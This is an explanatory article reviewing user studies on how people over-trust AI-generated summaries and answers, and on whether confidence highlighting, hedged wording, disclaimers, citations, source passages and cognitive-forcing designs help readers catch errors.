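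Most people who read a plain-language summary would never have read the paper. Suppose 300 people would read a study's summary but only 10 would read the paper. If a quarter of the summary's readers come away with too broad a belief, the other 225 are still correctly informed. Even if all 10 readers of the paper understood it, the summary does more good than the paper alone unless misleading one person does almost three times as much harm as informing one person does good. Misleading someone about a drug could easily do that much harm, though misleading someone about butterflies probably wouldn't.

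Summaries can often be clear without making broad claims, though this argument assumes they can't. Peters and Chin-Yee describe a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, which LLaMA 3.3 summarised as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people. The summary could have been: "In a 26-week trial, young people with type 2 diabetes controlled their blood sugar better on dulaglutide than on a placebo, but the drug had no effect on their body mass index." That sentence is longer but hardly more difficult, and it gives a parent two useful facts that the shorter version leaves out. Markowitz's results support using simpler words and sentences, but not making broader claims.

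Keeping a study's limits in the summary would not remove the easiness effect, because even an accurate summary can make people feel that they don't need a doctor. Fradera thinks that making science accessible is too valuable to give up for this reason. That seems right for people who would otherwise learn nothing about the research, but less clear for a patient who would otherwise have asked a doctor. The experiments recorded only whether people wanted an expert's advice, not whether they got it.

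### Illusions among scientists

Scientists also rely on summaries, especially outside their own specialism. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (*Nature*, 2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the cognitive scientist M. J. Crockett argue that AI could lead science to produce more while understanding less. They describe four roles that scientists imagine for AI: searching and summarising the literature, standing in for human research participants, analysing complex data and judging papers. In each role, AI seems to overcome a human weakness, such as limited time or bias, which makes it tempting to trust.

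Messeri and Crockett expect scientists who use AI to be prone to three illusions. Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do. They may believe they are considering every possible hypothesis when they are considering only those that AI can help them test. And they may think AI is objective when it reflects the viewpoints of its makers and those in its training data. If many laboratories use the same tools, they could all develop the same blind spots. Messeri and Crockett argue that these risks exist, but they do not test whether scientists who use AI overestimate their understanding.

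Shiffrin and colleagues reply that scientists had illusions of understanding long before AI. In their example, Isaac Newton was asked in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was the most likely. He calculated the right answer but explained it with reasoning that would have failed on slightly different problems. They argue that scientists can come to believe they understand the causes of something because a model predicts it well, whether or not the model involves AI. This makes it harder to blame AI for any particular illusion, but it also supports Messeri and Crockett's concern, since AI can supply accurate predictions that almost nobody can explain.

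Expertise may offer some protection. In the 2026 study by Peters and colleagues, most scientists interpreted general claims more cautiously than laypeople did. But those claims came from psychology and medicine, where most of the experts had trained. A chemist who reads an AI summary of a clinical trial may be little better able to judge it than a layperson.

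## Marking uncertainty and warning readers

If software marked the parts of a summary most likely to be wrong, readers who can't judge the summary themselves could check it in the right places. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this with coloured highlighting in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. When a language model gave people wrong information, about twice as many made the right decision with the highlighting as without it. But the researchers made sure the highlighting fell on the errors, which real software can do only some of the time.

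### Comparing cars with a language model

In the first of two experiments, 90 Americans imagined that they ran a delivery service. In each of five tasks, they chose between two SUVs, and the right choice was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Fifty-one of them used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in text without links, and the rest used an ordinary search engine.

| | Ordinary search | Language model |
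|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Right decisions on the four routine tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% (not significant) |
| Right decisions on the last task | 93% | 47% |

The researchers had chosen the last task to make the model fail. The model tended to give the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car appear smaller.

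The 47% who chose correctly never saw this error, because they had put the question in their own words or asked for one measurement at a time, and the model had answered correctly. All 27 people who received a wrong answer chose the wrong car, and none refined the question. People who used the language model rated its results as reliable as search users rated theirs, and they enjoyed the experience much more (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10).

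In the second experiment, all 120 participants used a language model. One group saw its measurements in plain text, another saw doubtful ones in red, and a third saw doubtful ones in red and the rest in green. On the last of three tasks, where the first answer was usually wrong, 26% of the plain-text group chose the right car, compared with 53% of the group that saw only red highlighting and 58% of the group that saw both colours.

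Highlighting helped because it made people submit more queries. On the last task they averaged 3.0 queries with red highlighting and 3.6 with both colours, compared with 2.2 without highlighting. Still, of the 31 people with highlighting who began that task by asking for a direct comparison of the two cars, only 15 asked a meaningful follow-up question.

Asking again also worked better than it would in ordinary use. Spatharioti and colleagues had secretly given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first in the last task, so a second query would normally return the right figures. A model without this help might repeat its mistake. The experiment is good evidence that people respond to highlighting, but it can't show how often real highlighting would prevent an error.

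### How software computes a confidence score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Spatharioti and colleagues coloured a number red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. For "47.2" they used the probability of "47".

Many words consist of several tokens, so their scores have to combine several probabilities. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, averaged the logarithms of the probabilities and converted the result back. For a word of *n* tokens, this gives

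uncertainty = 1 − (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*).

If the three parts of a word have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36 and its cube root is 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is 29%.

These probabilities measure how likely the model is to choose each word, not how likely a statement is to be true. If "big" and "large" fit equally well, the model may give each a low probability even though both are correct. It may also give a high probability to a wrong figure it has learned.

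Software can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared both methods with token probabilities and hedging phrases such as "probably", using multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities matched the models' accuracy best, followed by repeated answers, hedging phrases and, last, stated percentages. Multiple-choice questions favour token probabilities, though, because the answer is a single letter and its wording can't vary.

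Measuring uncertainty by comparing repeated answers can miss errors in a summary. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual claims, notes that agreement between answers is highest when a model makes the same false claim every time. A score based on agreement then shows the least doubt about a false claim.

### A useful score and a useless one

Suppose the homeowner reads 100 summaries, ten of them wrong, and the software flags 20 as doubtful. The table compares a score that tends to be low for wrong summaries with one unrelated to accuracy.

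| | Useful score | Useless score |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong summaries flagged | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Right summaries flagged | 12 of 90 | 18 of 90 |
| Chance that a flagged summary is wrong | 40% | 10% |
| Chance that an unflagged summary is wrong | 2.5% | 10% |

In the earlier example, a three-minute check caught four in five errors and a missed error wasted 100 minutes, so checking saved time overall when the error rate was above 3.75%. With the useful score, the homeowner should check the flagged summaries and skip the rest. The checks take her an hour and save 640 minutes, for a net gain of 580 minutes. Checking all 100 summaries would gain her only 500 minutes, because most of those checks would find nothing.

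With the useless score, an hour spent on the flagged summaries saves only 160 minutes. She should check everything, but she may assume the other 80 summaries are safe when eight of them are wrong. *SpanUQ* warns of this risk, since readers may reasonably infer that someone has verified the unhighlighted text.

Good calibration is not enough to make a score useful. Since nine in ten summaries are right, software that showed "90% confident" beside every one would be perfectly calibrated, but the homeowner couldn't tell which ones to check. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, the useful score in the table has a discrimination of 83% and the useless one 50%, the same as guessing.

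Steyvers and colleagues compared how well language models' own confidence scores and people's confidence in the models distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The models' scores reached 75 to 78% on this measure, while the confidence of people who read the models' explanations reached 59 to 60%. The scores contained information about which answers to doubt, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

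### Putting doubt into words

One way to pass this information on is to change the wording. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose with each step. They then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's own score, to simulate a model that hedges when it should. In these cases, readers' confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

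Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, however. Most knew little about the subjects, so they had no better answer when they doubted the model. A reader with access to a source can do better if she opens it.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and let them look things up. Most of the questions came with an answer from Microsoft's Copilot, and the team chose the questions so that half of Copilot's answers were wrong. For some participants, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but…"). The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

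| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| When the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| When the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine points, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Neither group that saw hedges clearly did better than people without AI, though people without AI would probably have done worse than everyone else if the AI had been more accurate. The AI answers also replaced many searches. An estimated 93% of people without AI searched the internet themselves, compared with 19% of those who saw AI answers without hedges.

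The researchers placed the hedges in this experiment at random, so a hedge gave no indication of whether an answer was wrong. The hedges still helped because half of the AI's answers were wrong, which made almost any added suspicion useful. With a more accurate tool, random hedges could do harm. Among people who saw impersonal hedges, a hedge raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. If the AI were right nine times in ten, the same changes would lower accuracy on hedged answers by about nine points. For first-person hedges, the loss would be between two and three points. These figures are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis.

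People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system. One participant complained that it was "very non-committal".

A hedge also has to mean the same thing to the reader as to the designer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". But they relied on more answers that began with the seemingly weaker "I would answer it's" (68%) than with "I'm pretty sure it's" (52%). Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI seemed when it used various phrases. Japanese speakers heard less certainty in the most confident phrases than speakers of the other languages did, so a translated hedge may not convey the same confidence as the original.

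Confident wording is risky if the model is often wrong. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people relied on about 65% of confidently worded answers. The researchers multiplied reliance rates like this one by how often each model was overconfident, and estimated the risk of relying on a wrong answer at nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

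### When more detail made people check less

In 2026, Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of showing an AI's confidence in its answers, although they used GPT-4o-mini, a much older model. As in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people answered eight hard medical questions, and the AI was wrong on half of them. The 192 participants saw no score, one score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading that made uncertain words redder.

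No display made people more accurate. All four groups answered between 62% and 66% of the questions correctly. The shading meant to signal doubt raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and by about as much when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Perhaps words with little red shading looked more trustworthy by comparison.

The diagram made people less likely to check. They clicked a link for an estimated 32% of questions with the diagram, compared with 56% without any score, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the scores as a form of checking. But the diagram also made people less confident in their own answers (3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25). Since their accuracy hardly changed, they may have become less overconfident.

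These results look less encouraging than those for highlighted car measurements. Judging by the worked example, this may be because Villavicencio and colleagues used the model's raw scores without making sure that low scores fell on errors. Checking was also harder. One participant reported verifying everything carefully and feeling very confident, but got half the questions wrong. The experiment can't show that the amount of detail caused the differences between displays, because the displays also looked different and the shaded words used another kind of score.

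### Disclaimers and AI labels

A disclaimer under every answer, like a score of 90% on every summary, doesn't help readers decide which ones to check. It could still help by correcting a reader's estimate of how often they are wrong. The homeowner who believed that 2% of summaries were wrong would start checking if she learned that the figure was 10%. But "AI can make mistakes" contains no figure, and she already knew that some summaries were wrong.

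*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared a disclaimer with a fuller explanation. In the first experiment, 603 Americans read either a neutral article or a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics. This is the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. After the article, some saw ChatGPT's own disclaimer, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Others read a 174-word explanation before the article about why AI text can mislead, for example because models learn from biased human writing and sometimes invent things.

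The disclaimer did not significantly change people's trust in AI or how far they adopted the article's claims. The explanation lowered their trust in AI, but they adopted the claims about as much. For both warnings, the data were nearly six times as likely if the warning had no effect on the article's influence as if it had one. People can apparently become warier of AI in general without doubting the text in front of them, perhaps because they don't know enough about the subject to find the text's faults.

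In a second experiment with 620 people, some read a correction after the article that described its evidence as largely incorrect and summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence by about a third of a standard deviation. A longer version of the explanation reduced it by a quarter of a standard deviation, which was not significant, but the two effects did not differ significantly. The article did not measurably influence people who received both the correction and the explanation.

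Corrections are of limited use for automatic summaries, because someone first has to know that the text is wrong. A search engine that could identify its wrong summaries would do better to fix them or not show them.

Many readers may not notice that a text comes from AI, even when it is labelled. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 German adults a short text about nutrition written by ChatGPT. For about half of them, a sentence directly below the text stated that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. When asked later, 58.5% of this group said that no source had been given, and only 35% (135 of 383) correctly named ChatGPT or AI. Some of the others may have noticed the label and forgotten it, since they wrote a message to a friend about the text before answering the question.

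The label did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the text. A nutrition scientist had confirmed that the texts were accurate, so this result is not a sign of excessive trust. Only 17 of the 569 people who wrote a usable message to their friend mentioned AI. König and colleagues describe this as 3% of those who noticed the label, but the 569 include people who never saw one. Among those who did, the share may have been around 6%.

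Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested a more specific form of warning. They looked for kinds of question on which a language model often fails and taught people to recognise them. People became better at predicting when the model would be wrong, but the answers they reached with its help did not become more accurate.

### The cost of too many warnings

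Warnings take up time and attention, and they can lead readers to reject correct answers, as some hedges on Copilot's answers did. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, some participants who saw shaded words found them a helpful guide, while others called them "visual noise". In pilot tests, Spatharioti and colleagues found highlighting with more than two colours less effective.

False alarms also become a bigger problem as summaries improve. Suppose only one summary in 100 is wrong, and the useful score from the table still flags 80% of wrong summaries and 13% of right ones. It will flag about 14 of every 100 summaries, and more than nine in ten of those will be right. The homeowner should still check them, since each check takes three minutes and saves her an average of 4.6 minutes. But she will find an error only about once in 22 checks, and she may well decide long before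 then that the red highlighting means nothing.

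## Source links, quoted passages and prompts to check

A link to the source lets readers check any sentence they doubt, even if the software can't detect which sentences are wrong. But it also makes a summary look well researched, even to readers who never open the link. Checking took the homeowner three minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 3.75% of summaries were wrong. A link straight to the right passage might cut this to 30 seconds, making checking worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.6%. She believes the rate is 2%, so with the link she should check. But if seeing the link makes her believe that only 0.5% of summaries are wrong, she will still skip the source, and she will trust the summary more than before.

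### Citations as a reason for trust

Sohn, Hong and Park write in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (2025 workshop paper) that a citation can raise trust in an AI answer even when the source is irrelevant, and that people who check an irrelevant source trust the answer much less. They cite an experiment in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) for both claims, but its results are less clear than the claims suggest.

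In that experiment, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five, displayed as small numbers. Hovering over a number revealed a web address. For some participants, the addresses came from searches for other people's questions and had nothing to do with the answer. Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so most of the increase came with the first citation.

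In Ding and colleagues' statistical model, citations added 0.39 points, but this gain was 0.27 points smaller when the citations were random. Random citations would therefore add about 0.13 points compared with no citations, a difference the researchers do not report testing directly. The 0.27-point reduction is also hard to explain, because a random citation looked just like a relevant one until someone hovered over it, and participants did this for fewer than 10% of the answers with citations. Chance differences between the groups may account for much of this reduction.

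The evidence that checking lowers trust is a correlation. Participants who hovered over citations tended to trust the answers less, but Ding and colleagues expected this because people who doubt an answer have more reason to check it. After checking a random citation, participants trusted the next few answers as much as before. The experiment recorded only hovering, so it can't show what happens when people open a source and read it.

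Sohn and colleagues did record this, but with only six participants. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and half came with an unrelated source. Participants opened the source for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% with an unrelated one. However, the published averages imply that when participants did not open the source, they accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% with a matching one. They could not tell whether a source matched without opening it, so the figures may contain a mistake. Participants who rejected an answer because its source was unrelated also had not necessarily spotted an error, since half of the answers were right.

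*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides much better evidence that irrelevant citations raise trust. In this preregistered experiment, 4,927 American adults read text from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects, such as gun control and how often adults need vaccines. Adding links made them trust the text more and feel more willing to share it. Invented or broken links had the same effect as valid ones. The effect was larger for people without a college degree, and it was statistically significant for only three of the nine subjects.

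Unlike a working link to a relevant page, an invented link is no reason to trust a text, so at least some of the added trust was unwarranted. Links also led people to click more and spend more time on the results. If most of them had opened the links, the broken ones would presumably have reduced their trust. In the experiment on ChatGPT with web links, only about one person in four clicked on any.

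### Passages, explanations or the whole article

A tool can also show readers the evidence directly. In a March 2026 user study, Irons, Cooper and colleagues compared three ways of doing this. Their 162 American participants checked facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that a language model had extracted from three popular articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, about 30% of which were wrong. The researchers made the errors plausible, for example by moving a Scottish study to Alberta.

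The researchers assigned 54 people to each kind of support. One group could open the full article as a PDF. A second group saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The second and third groups could not open the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
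| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or confidence, but they made different mistakes. Let *a* be the share of right answers that people accepted and *r* the share of wrong answers they caught. With 30% of answers wrong,

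correct judgements = 0.7*a* + 0.3*r*

answers accepted = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *r*).

Solving these for each group gives approximate rates:

| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |

People with explanations missed more than half of the errors. At these rates, if 30 of 100 answers were wrong, someone checking them all would catch about 22 errors in 76 minutes with the article, 24 in 55 minutes with the passages and 12 in 42 minutes with the explanations. The times are approximate because the researchers timed only correct judgements.

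If fewer answers were wrong, say 10%, and people behaved in the same way, those given explanations would judge 92% of answers correctly, compared with 89% for those given the article and 84% for those given the passages. Explanations would then appear to be the best option, although people given them would still miss six in ten of the wrong answers.

Irons and colleagues attribute the difference to what each tool does for the reader. The passages save her from searching, but she still has to compare the answer with the evidence. An explanation also gives her a conclusion, so she can easily stop thinking about the evidence. This probably accounts for both the faster judgements and the missed errors.

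The way the researchers produced the explanations must also have contributed. They asked the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. It sometimes objected instead, and they kept those objections. But the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. Participants therefore had reason to expect an independent check, and they couldn't consult the article and see that they were often reading a one-sided defence. A model asked to look for mistakes might have helped people catch more of them.

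The explanations raised participants' trust in the AI that had produced the answers, but these participants did not trust the explanations any more than other groups trusted the article or the passages. Their higher trust in the AI may have made them accept more answers, or they may have concluded that the AI was reliable because they had accepted so many.

All three groups were about equally accurate for places and technologies, but for lists and summaries, people with the article did better than people with explanations. People with passages accepted the fewest lists and summaries, perhaps because they rejected whatever they couldn't confirm, and three paragraphs did not always contain everything in a long answer.

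These figures describe only people who looked at the evidence, because the researchers excluded articles whose evidence participants had hardly opened. Readers who are free to ignore a passage would catch fewer errors.

### Search results beside the answer

A reader can also check an answer against sources the model did not choose. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested this with 560 Americans. Each saw nine answers from language models to general questions. Three were accurate, three contained a minor error and three a major one. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw a picture of the top three Google results for each question. The third group had to run a Google search, using a suggested query or their own, and could open the pages they found.

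Participants rated how accurate each answer was and how confident they were in that rating, both on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | No results | Fixed results | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceived accuracy** | | | |
| Accurate answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| **Confidence in the rating** | | | |
| Accurate answers | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
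| Minor errors | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.73 |
| Major errors | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.90 |

Both kinds of search results made people more sceptical of wrong answers but not of right ones, which is better than making them suspicious of every answer. But the improvement was modest. Even people who had searched rated answers with minor errors well above the middle of the scale, although about 91% of the search results they found included a correct answer.

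People who searched for themselves were no better at spotting errors than people given fixed results. Searching did make them rate accurate answers higher, and they were more confident in those ratings than either of the other groups. They were also significantly more confident than people with fixed results when rating answers with major errors. Fisher and colleagues similarly found that searching makes people feel more knowledgeable than reading the same material does. However, the extra confidence in accurate answers may have been justified, and the two rating scales can't be combined into a bias score.

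People in both search groups rated the language model lower overall (about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55 without search results). A company that helps its users find mistakes may therefore make its product less popular. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people who had chosen to check an answer might appreciate the help more.

### Coverage, depth and warrant

A link is useful for checking only if it leads to evidence for the claim. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, propose that AI tools report how well their summaries meet this condition. The title refers to Douglas Adams's story of a computer that gives "42" as the answer to a question nobody remembers. They argue that a summary without its context can be just as useless, and they express its value at length *L* as

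*V*(*L*) = *R*(*L*) × *U*(*L*) / *C*(*L*).

*R* is how much of the source the reader can reconstruct, *C* is the attention that reading requires, and *U* is whether she can use the text for her purpose. Shortening a long summary usually raises its value, because the reader saves a lot of attention and loses little information. But past some point, shortening removes the conditions under which the summary's claims hold, and *U* drops sharply, which lowers the summary's value.

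How long a summary needs to be depends on the reader's question. Someone deciding whether to read a paper may need only its main result, while someone writing a medical guideline has to know which patients the result applies to. Spitale and Germani argue that links make shorter summaries safe because readers can find the missing conditions in the source. The formula illustrates their argument and does not come from data, and it assumes that readers will follow the links when they need to.

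They propose three measures of how easily a reader can do this:

- **Coverage** is the share of claims that have a link to a source.
- **Depth** is the effort it takes to get from a claim to the passage that supports it.
- **Warrant** is whether the source really does support the claim.

Suppose the homeowner's summary makes four claims about heat pumps.

| Claim | Link | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
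| They can draw heat from freezing air | Opens at the relevant sentence | The sentence supports the claim |
| Modern ones are efficient in winter | Opens a forty-page report | Page 31 supports the claim |
| They cut heating bills by a third | Opens an installer's home page | Nothing about bills |
| They last about 15 years | None | – |

Coverage is 75%, since three of the four claims have links. Warrant is two out of three, since two of the linked sources support their claims. Depth is a few seconds for the first claim and perhaps several minutes for the second, though Spitale and Germani don't specify a unit. Only half of the four claims have a source that supports them, but a reader who only noticed the links would think that three-quarters did.

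A summary could score perfectly on all three measures and still not mention the backup heater. A link that opens at the exact sentence could even make her less likely to find out about it, because she would no longer have to look through the report. The measures also don't show whether a claim is true.

Spitale and Germani cite *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) to show that warrant is the weakest point. In that paper, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 language models as research agents that search the web and write reports with citations. Among the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim in only 39 to 77% of cases, depending on the model. With the three open models included, the range was 24 to 77%.

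A quick look at the source can mislead readers. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but only 48% supported the claim. A reader who checked only that the page was on the right subject would usually be reassured, but about half of those pages would not support the claim.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%, apparently because more searching gave the models more material to mix up. The average fall was 42 percentage points, or more than half of the original level, though Spitale and Germani describe it as about 42%.

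The method may exaggerate the problem. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including any that the citation was not meant to cover. A language model then judged whether the page supported each sentence and counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The study of AI Overviews found support for 89% of claims, but it counted a claim as supported if any of the cited pages supported it, and Overviews are much shorter than research reports.

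Software can test one part of warrant before anyone reads the text by searching the source for a quotation's exact words. *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that underlines each quotation in green, yellow or red according to how closely it matches the source. Unlike the confidence highlighting in the car experiment, these colours don't depend on the model's probabilities. The tool underlined 84 of 1,340 quotations in yellow or red, and the researchers confirmed that 79 of those 84 were wrong. Of the 79, the model had invented 37 and attributed 36 to the wrong source.

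Twenty-six creative professionals edited scripts about climate change using both the tool and a plainer version with ordinary citations. With the coloured underlines, they hovered over quotations and citations an average of 21 times, compared with 3.5 times in the plainer version. They also trusted the tool more (5.1 out of 7, compared with 4.6). But they opened only slightly more sources, 2.6 on average compared with 1.8, and this difference could be due to chance. The extra trust may have been reasonable, because the software had checked the wording for them. However, a green underline shows only that the words appear in the source, not that they support the point the AI used them to make.

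### Making readers think first

All of these aids depend on people choosing to use them. Some designers instead interrupt readers before they can accept an answer, a technique called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in each, and chose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, but for a quarter of the meals its suggestions missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

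The researchers tried three forms of cognitive forcing. In one, people had to click a button to see the suggestion. In another, they made their own choice first and could then change it. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the photograph. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
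|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right choices and lowered the share of people who followed the AI from 64% to 48%. But people still did much worse on these meals than those who had no AI. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 67% with cognitive forcing and 72% without it, which cancelled out most of the benefit. The three designs did not differ significantly.

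These results agree with the web search experiments, in which people were less overconfident if they had to wait for results or answer questions themselves first. But the delay slows readers down, since thirty seconds is longer than people in the study by Irons and colleagues spent judging an answer with an explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The dislike was mild. On five-point scales, people rated the AI with cognitive forcing as more complex (2.95, compared with 2.64), but they were not significantly less willing to use it often or less trusting of it. The conclusion also relies partly on a correlation in which people who liked and trusted the system did worse when it was wrong. This could be because people who trust an AI follow its advice more, whatever the design.

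The researchers also found that people who enjoy thinking hard benefited more from cognitive forcing. When the AI was wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient to remove and the right replacement 11% of the time with cognitive forcing and 2% without it, compared with 6% and 3% for everyone else. But both groups improved by about 20 percentage points at choosing the ingredient to remove.

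A gentler approach is to teach people how to check. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, built a chatbot that sits beside the search results and coaches people in judging sources. For example, it asks what would make a source reliable or suggests seeing what other sites say about it, but it won't answer the question itself. Markus Bink also led the experiment on featured snippets, and this study used similar medical questions, such as whether traction helps with back pain.

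The researchers randomly assigned 261 people to see ordinary links, links with an AI overview, or links with both an overview and the chatbot. They had instructed the overview to give the wrong answer if someone asked the medical question directly.

| | Links only | With overview | With overview and chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 65.9% | 43.2% | 52.2% |
| Opened at least one result | 85.2% | 64.2% | 42.4% |
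| Confidence (1–7) | 5.33 | 5.27 | 5.08 |

People with the chatbot were right nine percentage points more often than people with only the overview, but in groups of this size that gap could easily be due to chance. Bink and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have reduced the harm from the wrong overview, because people who had it were not significantly less accurate than people with links alone. This is weak evidence, since their accuracy was still almost 14 points lower, and the difference missed only the strict threshold the researchers had set for testing several hypotheses.

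The chatbot also seems to have replaced some of the checking it recommended. Nearly everyone in that group used it, for about three minutes on average, and most talked to it before they searched. Fewer than half then opened a search result. Across the whole experiment, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, and those who didn't were right 40% of the time. People who open results may be more careful anyway, so this doesn't show how much opening a result helped.

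The search results could also mislead people. There were about twice as many previews with a yes answer to the medical question as with a no answer, and people overwhelmingly clicked the ones with a yes answer. That helped with melatonin, which does work for jet lag, and 89% answered correctly. Only 33% were right about traction, which does not help with back pain.

Some participants appreciated the coaching, and one said "it made me think rather than just searching without thinking". Others found it tedious and wanted the chatbot to give them the answer. The researchers expected the study to last seven minutes, and the chatbot's questions took about three. Someone with a real back problem might be more patient.
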